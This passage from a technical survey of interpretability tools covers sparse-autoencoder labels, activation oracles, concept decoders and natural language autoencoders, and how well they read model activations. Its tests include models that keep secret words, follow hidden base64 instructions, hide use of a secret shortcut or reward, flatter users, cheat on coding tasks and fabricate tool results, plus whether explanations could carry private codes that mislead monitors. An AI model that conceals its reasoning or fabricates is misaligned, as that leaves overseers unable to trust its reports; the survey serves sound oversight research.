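Labels are cheap to write but cost much more to test. Most of the figures below come from Paulo and colleagues, who used 2024 prices for Llama 3.1 70B and tested each label on 100 passages. The figures for the labelling agent come from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). The agent proposes a label, tests it on the SAE and revises it, which takes 13 calls to GPT-4o mini per feature and costs 34 times as much as writing a label in one go.

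| Task | Cost per million features |
|---|---|
| Write a label in one go | $200 |
| Write and revise a label with an agent | $6,000 |
| Test by detection | $5,900 |
| Test by fuzzing | $6,800 |
| Test by simulation, whole passage at once | $36,000 |
| Test by simulation, token by token | $187,000 |

The 27-billion-parameter model in *Qwen-Scope* has 64 layers, so its dictionaries contain about 5.2 million features at each sparsity setting. At these prices, labelling all of them would cost about $1,050, and testing every label by detection would cost another $31,000. Some features would still lack a label because they are rarely active. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% were never active in their 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%.

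Once the labels exist, reading a token means running the encoder and looking up the labels of the active features. For the same Qwen model, the encoder needs 5,120 × 82,000, or about 420 million, multiplications per token at one layer. That is about 82,000 times as many as a linear probe needs, but only 1.6% of what the model uses to process the token. Reading all 64 layers would take about as much computation as running the model a second time.

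With 50 active features per token, a 2,000-token response produces 100,000 entries at a single layer, which is too many for a person to read. Researchers therefore have to rank or filter the features, as the Qwen team did when it sorted them by activity on the faulty answer. A concept that is weakly active, or active on only a few tokens, may never reach the top of the list.

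## Language models trained to answer questions about activations

A researcher can give an activation to a language model trained to read activations and ask about it in English, instead of sorting through long lists of labelled features. The researcher might ask whether the user is upset, or what word the model that produced the activation is avoiding. Unlike a linear probe, the trained language model can attempt any question.

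This works because a language model's layers only see vectors, so a researcher can supply one that didn't come from a token. The prompt contains placeholders, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", and an activation from the model under study goes in at each of the first three question marks. Some versions replace the placeholder's vector entirely. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead add the activation at an early layer, after rescaling it:

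h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

Here h is the residual stream at the placeholder, v is the inserted activation and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and gives h′ = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the reading model accept activations from any layer, but it discards their length. When the researchers replaced h at the same layer instead of adding to it, the activations' length grew 100,000-fold during training.

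Untrained models can sometimes interpret an inserted activation, but they do so unreliably. In 2024 Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains the reading model on questions with known answers. The answers come from the context that produced the activations. For example, a system prompt (the instructions a developer places before a conversation) tells the assistant to talk like a pirate. The researchers save activations from the system prompt, from the user's message, or from the message and the reply, and pair them with a question about the assistant's tone. Training then minimises

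loss = − average of log p(answer | question, activations)

Such examples are easy to produce in bulk because nobody has to know how the model represents pirates. However, the answers are based on the context, and the activation at the chosen tokens may contain no information about the pirate. In that case, training still rewards the reader model for guessing the answer.

### Activation oracles

Early LatentQA models answered narrow sets of questions, for instance about system prompts or a model's beliefs about its user. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a general-purpose reader, which they call an activation oracle, and widened the training data to about a million examples of three kinds:

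- 64,000 are LatentQA questions about system prompts.
- 336,000 are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true or a film review is positive.
- 600,000 are context prediction. The oracle receives activations from a stretch of text and has to write the tokens that came just before or just after it.

Context prediction is self-supervised. The text itself provides the answers, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. The oracle is never asked to predict the tokens that the activations come from, so it can't succeed by naming the token at each position. Training on this task also seems to help the oracle answer other questions. With the total held at 400,000 examples, an oracle trained on a mixture that was 60% context prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on the other two kinds of example, and training on the full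 million examples gave better results still.

The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, and training usually changes only a small set of added weights. For the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, training took about 12 hours on an H100 chip, compared with thousands of hours for a transcoder. Asking the oracle a question takes about as much compute as getting a short reply from the original model.

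The main tests used fine-tuned models, although the oracle had been trained only on activations from the original versions. One test used 20 copies of Gemma 2, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The researchers told each model to say the word, collected activations while it processed that instruction, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which used the logit lens.

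In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions written in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is weaker evidence that the oracle can read a hidden state, because the encoded instruction was in the prompt and the oracle could in principle have recovered the string and decoded it. The oracle also beat the earlier interpretability methods at finding which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. But on one of the three kinds of secret, it did no better than having the model continue a user message that begins "The secret is", which needs no access to activations.

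The researchers also tested whether an oracle could help identify harmful fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports, mixed half and half with ordinary chat. They then asked the original and fine-tuned versions of each model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and asked the oracle to describe the difference. An investigating agent based on GPT-5 read ten of these descriptions and guessed the topic of the training.

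The guesses averaged about 2 out of 5, matching an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the guess was roughly right about the subject, such as finance, but missed that anything was wrong with the advice. Anthropic's *activation oracles*, a summary of the work, describes the oracles as uncovering misalignment, which overstates the result of this test. The oracles may not have been able to score higher, though, because only one of the six models misbehaved significantly outside its own subject.

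### Passing answers through a list of concepts

An oracle gives no indication of which part of an activation led to its answer. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to fix this by splitting the reader in two. An encoder compresses each activation into a short list of concepts, and a decoder, which is a language model, has to answer the question from that list alone. The encoder computes

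a′ = W(emb) TopK( W(enc) a + b )

where a is the activation, W(enc) scores it against 32,768 learned concepts, TopK keeps the 16 highest scores for that token, and W(emb) turns the result back into a vector for the decoder. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to choose concepts that are useful for many questions.

The encoder's formula is almost the same as a sparse autoencoder's, but the training goal is different. Huang and colleagues cut web passages into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B reads the first two, the encoder compresses its activations on the second, and the decoder uses the compressed activations to predict the third. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about what Llama assumes about its user, such as marital status or employment.

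The decoder's predictions improved steadily with more training text, and from 36 million tokens onwards it answered questions about unfamiliar user attributes about as well as a LatentQA model that reads whole activations. The concepts also became easier to label, but this levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and sparse autoencoders with 50 active features overtook them. Autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions levelled off in the same way, so the prediction objective probably caused the plateau. In a run of 72 million tokens without an extra loss term to revive unused concepts, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive.

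The most interesting tests involve things that Llama doesn't report about itself. The researchers asked it for prime numbers it hadn't memorised, such as the 9,973rd, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a mathematical explanation. The decoder often revealed the hint, although with the 16-concept limit it did so only after 72 million tokens of training. In another test, the researchers hid requests for dangerous instructions inside a story about a dream. The decoder correctly identified what Llama was about to do in 50% of cases, compared with fewer than 30% for every other method.

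The short list can reduce accuracy. For another jailbreak, removing the bottleneck when running the decoder more than tripled the decoder's success, even though it had never received uncompressed activations in training. The list can also be hard to read. In one example, the model had assumed the user was male, and the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

The researchers also use the concepts to check surprising answers. Llama usually says it refuses harmful requests for the sake of the user's safety, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. A concept whose label mentions legal contexts was among the most active for 48 of the 50 requests, but this is weak evidence because the label also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is stronger for the decoder's explanation of why Llama ranks 9.11 above 9.9.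 The decoder mentioned dates and times about 30% of the time, and date concepts were active in over 90% of cases. The explanation is convincing because earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates.

### Whether a model explains itself best

Activation oracles usually start as copies of the model they read. A copy seems the natural choice for interpreting that model's activations, but a more capable model might do it better. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two.

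They trained explainers to answer three kinds of question: what text activates a feature; what would happen if an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaced the corresponding one in "Paris is the capital of"; and whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint, would change the answer. The training answers came from existing interpretability methods. Unlike LatentQA's questions about context, the second and third kinds are about causes. The researchers report that, on all three kinds, models explained themselves better than other models explained them.

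The figures below are for the first kind, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model being explained. The first column shows how closely a description matches a feature's existing label, out of 100. The others show how well a description predicts where a direction is active, as a correlation multiplied by 100. All the explainers were trained only on sparse-autoencoder features, not on whole activations or differences between activations.

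| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained translation | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Llama 3.1 8B clearly beats Qwen3-8B and its own 70-billion-parameter relative, especially on whole activations. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model from the same family, does just as well. The 70-billion-parameter model needs a matrix to translate the activations into its own format, and training that matrix beforehand raised its score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from sharing a format for activations, and less from any special knowledge a model has of itself.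 The advantage is still a good practical reason to start from a copy. A self-explainer matched the method in the last row with only 0.8% of the training data.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) avoids the translation problem by not moving activations. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to take a third role besides user and assistant, an "observer" that answers questions about the assistant from within the same conversation. In one kind of training example, the researchers hide an instruction from the observer and ask it to explain the resulting behaviour. In others, the observer predicts what the assistant will do, including after prompt edits generated with the CHIVE procedure, and the researchers check its predictions against the assistant's real responses.

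Across five tests that included flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle. Two larger models trained on the same data reached only 0.684 and 0.647. They are weak baselines for testing self-knowledge, because a more capable outside model with none of this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The observer's lead of 0.08 over that model is a better guide to what the observer adds, and it vanished when both could reason before answering (0.823 against 0.822). The researchers also leave open whether the observer describes internal states or has only learned to predict how the assistant behaves.

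### Recovering the text instead of reading the state

Suppose a researcher gives an oracle the activation at the line break of the carrot couplet and asks how the next line will end. The oracle answers "with the word 'rabbit'". It may have found "rabbit" in the activation, or it may have recovered the words "had to grab it" and inferred a rhyme, as any capable language model could. The second route, text inversion, would give the same answer for a model that never plans its rhymes, so a correct answer produced this way is not evidence that the model planned the rhyme.

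Oracles should be good at text inversion, since context prediction makes up 60% of their training. But someone who has the transcript can already read the text, so inversion gives them nothing new. Tests should therefore ask about information that is in the model but not in the text.

Millicent Li and colleagues proposed such a test, PersonaQA, in 2025. They trained models on facts about invented people, then supplied only a person's name and asked about the facts. Karvonen and colleagues report that the LatentQA models in that study did not do significantly better than chance. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 people, each with six attributes such as a favourite food and a favourite board game. When the prompt is "My name is Maria Silva", the information that Maria loves pizza can come only from the activations.

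For the open models, the share of correct answers rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full mixture. For Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 35%, and the wider mixture made no clear difference. The oracles therefore extract some information that isn't in the text. This is a small part of the information the models have learned, since they correctly answer over 80% of open-ended questions about these people when asked directly. But a model may not retrieve someone's favourite food when it reads their name, and linear probes reached only 25% on a related dataset.

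An oracle can also answer from its own memory. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, by Jakkli and colleagues (2026), gives the example of topics that Chinese models censor. An oracle made from Qwen3 has learned the same facts as Qwen3, so even without using the activation, it can describe what Qwen3 is withholding about Tiananmen Square. In some cases it revealed more when given no activation. Training it to answer questions seems to have weakened the oracle's own censorship.

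### Trouble on safety tasks

Jakkli and colleagues, working in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested the released Qwen3 oracles on tasks unlike their training data. About half the answers to open-ended questions about the model's reasoning were too vague to be wrong. When pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up.

On three tasks that ruled out text inversion, the oracles performed at or barely above chance. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote any of it. It repeatedly gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

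The second task concerned sycophancy. Qwen3 32B changed its verdict on a moral dilemma to suit the user, then gave reasons without mentioning the user. The oracle had to tell this reasoning apart from reasoning written without pressure to suit the user, and its best AUC was 0.60.

For the third, the researchers prepared pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a necessary fact removed. They looked for neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both. Because the words were identical, any difference in the oracle's answers had to come from the rest of the activation. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

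The oracles did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. In one example, the model was using an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the researchers rewrote its working so that it checked the last digit instead. The oracle read activations from the same tokens in both versions, ". Wait,", and correctly changed its explanation. But in the new version, "units digit" appeared just before those tokens. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct change repeated a nearby keyword.

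The oracle succeeded on some tasks closer to its training data. When the researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the text still looked normal. Jakkli and colleagues take their results as evidence against using the released oracles as general safety tools, though they think the problems can be fixed. They recommend that every future test include a run without activations.

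### Better questions and a benchmark

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) addresses several of these problems. It attributes much of the vagueness to the LatentQA data, whose questions concern details of a prompt that the activations may not contain. For the replacement data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

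Bauer and colleagues also released AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles that includes Jakkli and colleagues' tasks on arithmetic, sycophancy and missing information, along with ratings for vagueness and invented details. Scores are adjusted so that 0 is chance performance. The new questions raised the original oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310, the largest single improvement. Adding text written by the model under study, activations from five neighbouring layers and a doubled injection strength raised it to 0.435. The evidence for using several layers is mixed, since the conference abstract of *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports no substantial gain from it. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

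They also dispute part of the earlier criticism. Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, so their accuracy looks like chance even when the probability they give to "yes" is informative. On a sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. The choice of metric can't fully explain the disagreement, because Jakkli and colleagues' figure of 0.60 was already an AUC. Differences in the model or the examples may account for the rest.

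The number of activations an oracle receives also matters. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's when it answered the same question from the full text, which suggests that the oracle did more than recover words. However, Bauer and colleagues found that reading the model's written reasoning gives the same insight in many settings. The oracles they trained on narrow tasks never clearly outperformed simple linear probes.

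*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) also points out that an oracle answers in a plain sentence with no sign of how certain it is. Bauer and colleagues address this by asking the same question ten times and checking how many of the answers agree. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only words that at least eight of the ten answers agreed on, 94.3% were right, but fewer than one case in five had such a word.

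*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on the activations of the secret-keeping model they will investigate can develop a blind spot for the secret. Other researchers are looking for better sources of training data. Bauer and colleagues expect that starting from a natural language autoencoder will eventually work better than context prediction, and Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training on a large collection of experiments on the model under study.

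Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, makes text inversion the goal by training a language model to write text that strongly activates a given direction in activation space. The reward is the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations that the text produces. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model, whereas an oracle's claim that a model is hiding something can't be checked this way. On Qwen3.6-27B, the generated texts activated 89% of held-out sparse-autoencoder features and matched new activations better than the best passages from a text collection. A reader still has to work out what the texts have in common, as with the passages that most strongly activate a feature.

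## Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English text, called an explanation, and the reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation without access to the original. Training rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so an NLA can train on any text that the model under study can process. Unlike an activation oracle, it does not need training questions with known answers, and its output is not limited to the questions a researcher thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026.

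Researchers can't grade an explanation of an activation directly, because nobody can look up what the activation means. Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), instead counts an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. The AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently built a smaller version, reporting early results in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

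### From activation to text and back

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer's prompt is an instruction to describe an activation vector in four or five snippets of text, with a placeholder where the vector goes. The activation replaces the placeholder's vector, whereas Karvonen and colleagues' oracles add the two at an early layer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale each activation to a fixed length before inserting it into the verbalizer, and the results depend noticeably on this length. The 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer under study works, and is much longer than an ordinary token's vector. The researchers suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers mostly intact and so reaches the layers that can interpret it.

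An NLA normally reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to that one, so if the NLA reads layer 40 of a 60-layer model, the reconstructor has 40 layers. It receives the explanation inside a prompt that begins "Summary of the following text". A learned matrix and constant then convert its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

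### Training the two halves

Plain copies of the model make a poor starting point because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token's vector and responds with nonsense. The researchers therefore use a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and save the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) puts the number of texts at about 500,000.

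The warm start gives an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4. It also gives the explanations their style of short paragraphs with topic headings, which persists through the rest of training. The explanations may also inherit Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

Next, the two halves train together to minimise

loss = average of ‖h − R(s)‖²

where h is an activation rescaled to length 1, s is an explanation that the verbalizer wrote for it, and R(s) is the reconstruction. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression, with s as the input and h as the target. The verbalizer needs a different method, because it outputs words, and a word can't change by a tiny amount in response to a tiny change in the weights. It learns by reinforcement learning instead, with the reward

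r = −‖h − R(s)‖²

For the open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If four explanations give squared errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the first becomes more likely and the last less likely. Both halves of the autoencoder update on every batch, each treating the other as fixed.

If the reconstruction also has length 1, the squared error equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If the mean activation has length 0.6, for example, the variance is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. A cosine of 0.9 then corresponds to an FVE of 1 − 0.2/0.64 ≈ 0.69, and a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to 0.375. This matters when comparing results because Chalnev reports a cosine of around 0.8 and no FVE.

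Nothing in the loss requires the explanations to be readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as FVE increased. Training therefore also penalises the verbalizer for drifting away from an earlier version of itself:

penalty = β × average of log [ V(s | h) / V₀(s | h) ]

Here V(s | h) is the probability that the verbalizer writes s for the activation h, V₀ is the same probability for the earlier version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing take V₀ from the start of the run and set β to 0.01.

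Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied a logarithm to the reward, because Gemma-3-27B has rare activations of enormous length that caused a few huge errors. Rescaling the activations has since made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal experiments without it, training was slower but the writing was clearer at the same FVE.

FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps adds about the same amount. The Claude NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. Others have had similar results on open models. For example, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* reports an increase from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps. Training involves a lot of text even for a small model. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs on Qwen3-8B, 500 steps produced about a million explanations, with 256 activations per step and eight explanations per activation.

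### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the carrot couplet again, this time in Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the explanation described a humorous poem and suggested endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit" and "For that is the habit of a rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", in their attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The explanation also quoted a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt, which is one reason the researchers look for repeated themes and put little weight on single details.

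To test whether the plan affected the second line, the researchers edited the explanation, changing only "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then steered the model at the line break with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited explanations. Errors common to both reconstructions cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

With steering, one version of the second line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Once the added vector was at least half as long as the activation itself, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But steering worked only about half the time. Some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

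The researchers also tried replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Claude 3.5 Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA had been trained on the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The Opus NLA may have been trained on a layer where the plan had less influence.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering may just have made that word more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones, and Opus almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took explanations from the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". Steering with the difference at that one token made odd answers more common and was more effective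 than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't specify which kind of number to write, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward. However, the behaviour itself depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

### Tests with known answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations with five tests in which they could tell from the context what the activation should contain, such as the user's occupation or whether a black square marks the right answers. They ran the tests at several points during the training of NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

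Scores rose with FVE for all three models, but some gains were small. The Opus NLA improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The missing information might be absent from the activation or hard to put into words, or the test might be noisy. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training but still did best on four of the five tests. FVE is therefore a reasonable measure of progress within one training run but a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

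A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests. Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model represents but can't report, such as a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. Qwen3-8B guessed these three things under 32 different wordings of the question, once from the text itself and once from explanations of its own activations on the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal knowledge a model fails to use when asked. An NLA would be less helpful to an investigator with access to a stronger model, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

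Explanations also lose information that a linear probe can find. Chalnev trained probes for six properties and compared them with GPT-5, which answered the same questions from an NLA's explanations. The figures are for the activation at the last token:

| Property | Linear probe | GPT-5 reading the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 81.0% | 61.3% |
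| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

The NLA had been trained only on English, and training on multilingual text raised the last figure to 78.5%. On arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, none of 50 explanations contained the right answer, although a probe could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time. Chalnev's NLA was a smaller effort than Anthropic's, with explanations of at most 128 tokens, so these gaps may overstate what a well-trained NLA would miss. The results still support Chalnev's advice to train a probe when the question is known in advance.

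### Private codes and copied text

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that only they can read. The explanations would then lead to good reconstructions without meaning what they appear to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the explanations' bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French, all of which preserve the meaning. If the reconstructor relied on hidden signals in the order or choice of words, FVE should have dropped sharply. It dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training.

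Compressing the explanation to two or three sentences reduced FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to be coherent, which removed contradictory claims. The researchers attribute these drops to lost information. That seems likely, although the gap may have grown late in training, and they expect that enough optimisation would eventually produce a code.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that the usual reconstruction score can't rule out a code. Suppose that a verbalizer writes "mouse" wherever it would have written "rabbit", and the other way round, and that the reconstructor reverses the swap before doing anything else. Every reconstruction stays the same, so FVE does too, but a human reader is now misled. The same holds for any one-to-one relabelling σ of texts, because the two changes cancel:

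(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. The couplet is evidence against this particular swap in the Opus NLA, since writing "mouse" in the explanation led the model to write "mouse".

The paper also introduces a more direct test, which applies a reconstructor from a different NLA to the explanations. Each conversation has one true description and up to eight false ones that differ from it in one or two claims. A reconstructor converts the explanation and all the descriptions into activations, then ranks the descriptions by how close their activations are to the explanation's. If the explanations use a private code, the verbalizer's own reconstructor should rank the descriptions better than one from a different NLA. The score is the improvement over a control that uses an explanation from another conversation, as a percentage of the largest possible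 improvement.

On explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations, the partner scored 17.8% and the outsider 18.1%, so there was no sign of a private code. On Gemma-3-12B, the partner scored 12.2 points higher than the outsider, which suggests that the pair shares some conventions an outsider misses. But when a paraphrase replaced the true description, the partner scored 18 points lower than the outsider, and the paper doesn't explain this reversal. The evidence for a private code in Gemma's NLA is therefore weak.

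Copying the input text is a simpler way to get a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the context, but they point out that an explanation has fewer than 500 tokens and can't reproduce the longer texts used in training. However, an NLA may not need to copy much. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on just the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range of the Claude NLAs, though the models differ. A good part of a typical FVE could therefore come from information that anyone with the transcript already has.

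### The cost of an explanation

Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on two nodes with eight H100 chips each, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes several times as long, even for a model a third of the size, while training an activation oracle takes a small fraction of the time.

Running an NLA is the larger problem. At about 500 tokens per explanation, describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at just one layer means generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full readings impractical beyond roughly this length, which many transcripts in real audits exceed. They also rule out reading every token a model produces during its own reinforcement learning, though probes or sparse autoencoders might need little enough compute to do so. Neuronpedia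 (2026) lets anyone try NLAs for free on Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, but at its default limit of 120 requests an hour and 16 tokens per request, a 10,000-token transcript would take over five hours.

Explanations can be shorter without much loss. *NLA explanations can be shortened* describes NLAs for Qwen3-8B whose training reward falls by a fixed amount λ for each token in the explanation. With λ = 0.001, explanations were 28% shorter and FVE was almost unchanged. With λ = 0.002, they were about 40% shorter and FVE fell by 0.015. A 40% saving would reduce the 5 million tokens to 3 million. Under the harshest penalty, the verbalizer mostly repeated the last few words of the input, which help the reconstructor a great deal but give a reader no new information.

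### Reading more layers and longer spans

Bazzani and Mossing extended NLAs in three ways, all on Qwen3-8B. The first lets an NLA read several layers at once. They tried this because their standard NLA, trained on layer 24, had named injected concepts more reliably when it was given activations from earlier layers. The multilayer version receives the activations from layers 8 to 35 at the same token, in 28 placeholders, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This version was better than the standard NLA at naming concepts injected at layer 12 and secret words that were easiest to read early in the model, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Having the reconstructor rebuild several layers brought no clear benefit.

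The second extension adds information from earlier tokens. It gives the verbalizer one extra vector, a weighted average over all earlier positions u:

p(t) = Σ a(u) B h(u)

a(u) = softmax( τ cos( h(t), C h(u) ) )

Here h(t) is the layer-24 activation at token t, B and C are learned matrices, and τ is a learned number that controls how strongly the average is weighted towards the best-matching positions. The extra vector helped the NLA identify when a book was written and made little difference elsewhere. The researchers also tried giving the verbalizer 12 consecutive activations directly. The longest passage its explanations then copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

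The third extension, the multiscale NLA, trains on averages over windows of w tokens, with each activation rescaled to length 1:

h̄(t) = (1/w) Σ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖,  for i = 0 to w − 1

Three-quarters of the training examples are single activations, and the rest use windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 explanations, or about 80,000 generated tokens, instead of the 5 million needed to explain each token separately.

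Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how long the relevant information lasts. In the Taboo models, which keep a secret word, the word appears in explanations mostly at the start of the assistant's turn, so wider windows made it harder to find. Wider windows helped when Qwen had to look up a record with a broken tool and made up the result, because signs of the fabrication, such as the phrase "mock license records", were about equally likely throughout the invented passage. They stopped helping once the window extended beyond that passage. Multiscale training improved the results for secret words and injected concepts in wide windows, with little loss on single tokens. But an investigator rarely knows the right width in advance.

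Bazzani and Mossing combined the first two extensions with a short final phase that rewards accurate claims, and the resulting NLA beat the standard one on most tests. It did no better at inferring a blogger's age or whether a misleading hint had changed Qwen's answer. They suggest the activations may contain little more information about either.

### Reusing an NLA on other models

Training an NLA for every version of a model would be expensive. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tests whether the four NLAs released with the original paper still work after the underlying models are fine-tuned. The NLAs read activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 32 of Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B.

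On 20 Taboo versions of each model, FVE rose by about 0.1 for Qwen, changed little for the two Gemma models, and fell for Llama by 0.31 on prompts about the secret word and 0.08 on neutral prompts. The rise for Qwen doesn't necessarily mean better explanations, because the researchers measured every version against the variance of the original model. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on a much more heavily trained version, Qwen2.5-Coder, which has had further training on 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly of code.

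They also used the NLAs to describe what fine-tuning had changed, by subtracting the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt. The verbalizer had trained only on whole activations, so they first tested whether it could handle vector arithmetic, using analogies like king − man + woman = queen. With activations taken at the words themselves, 80–87% of explanations contained the right answer, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

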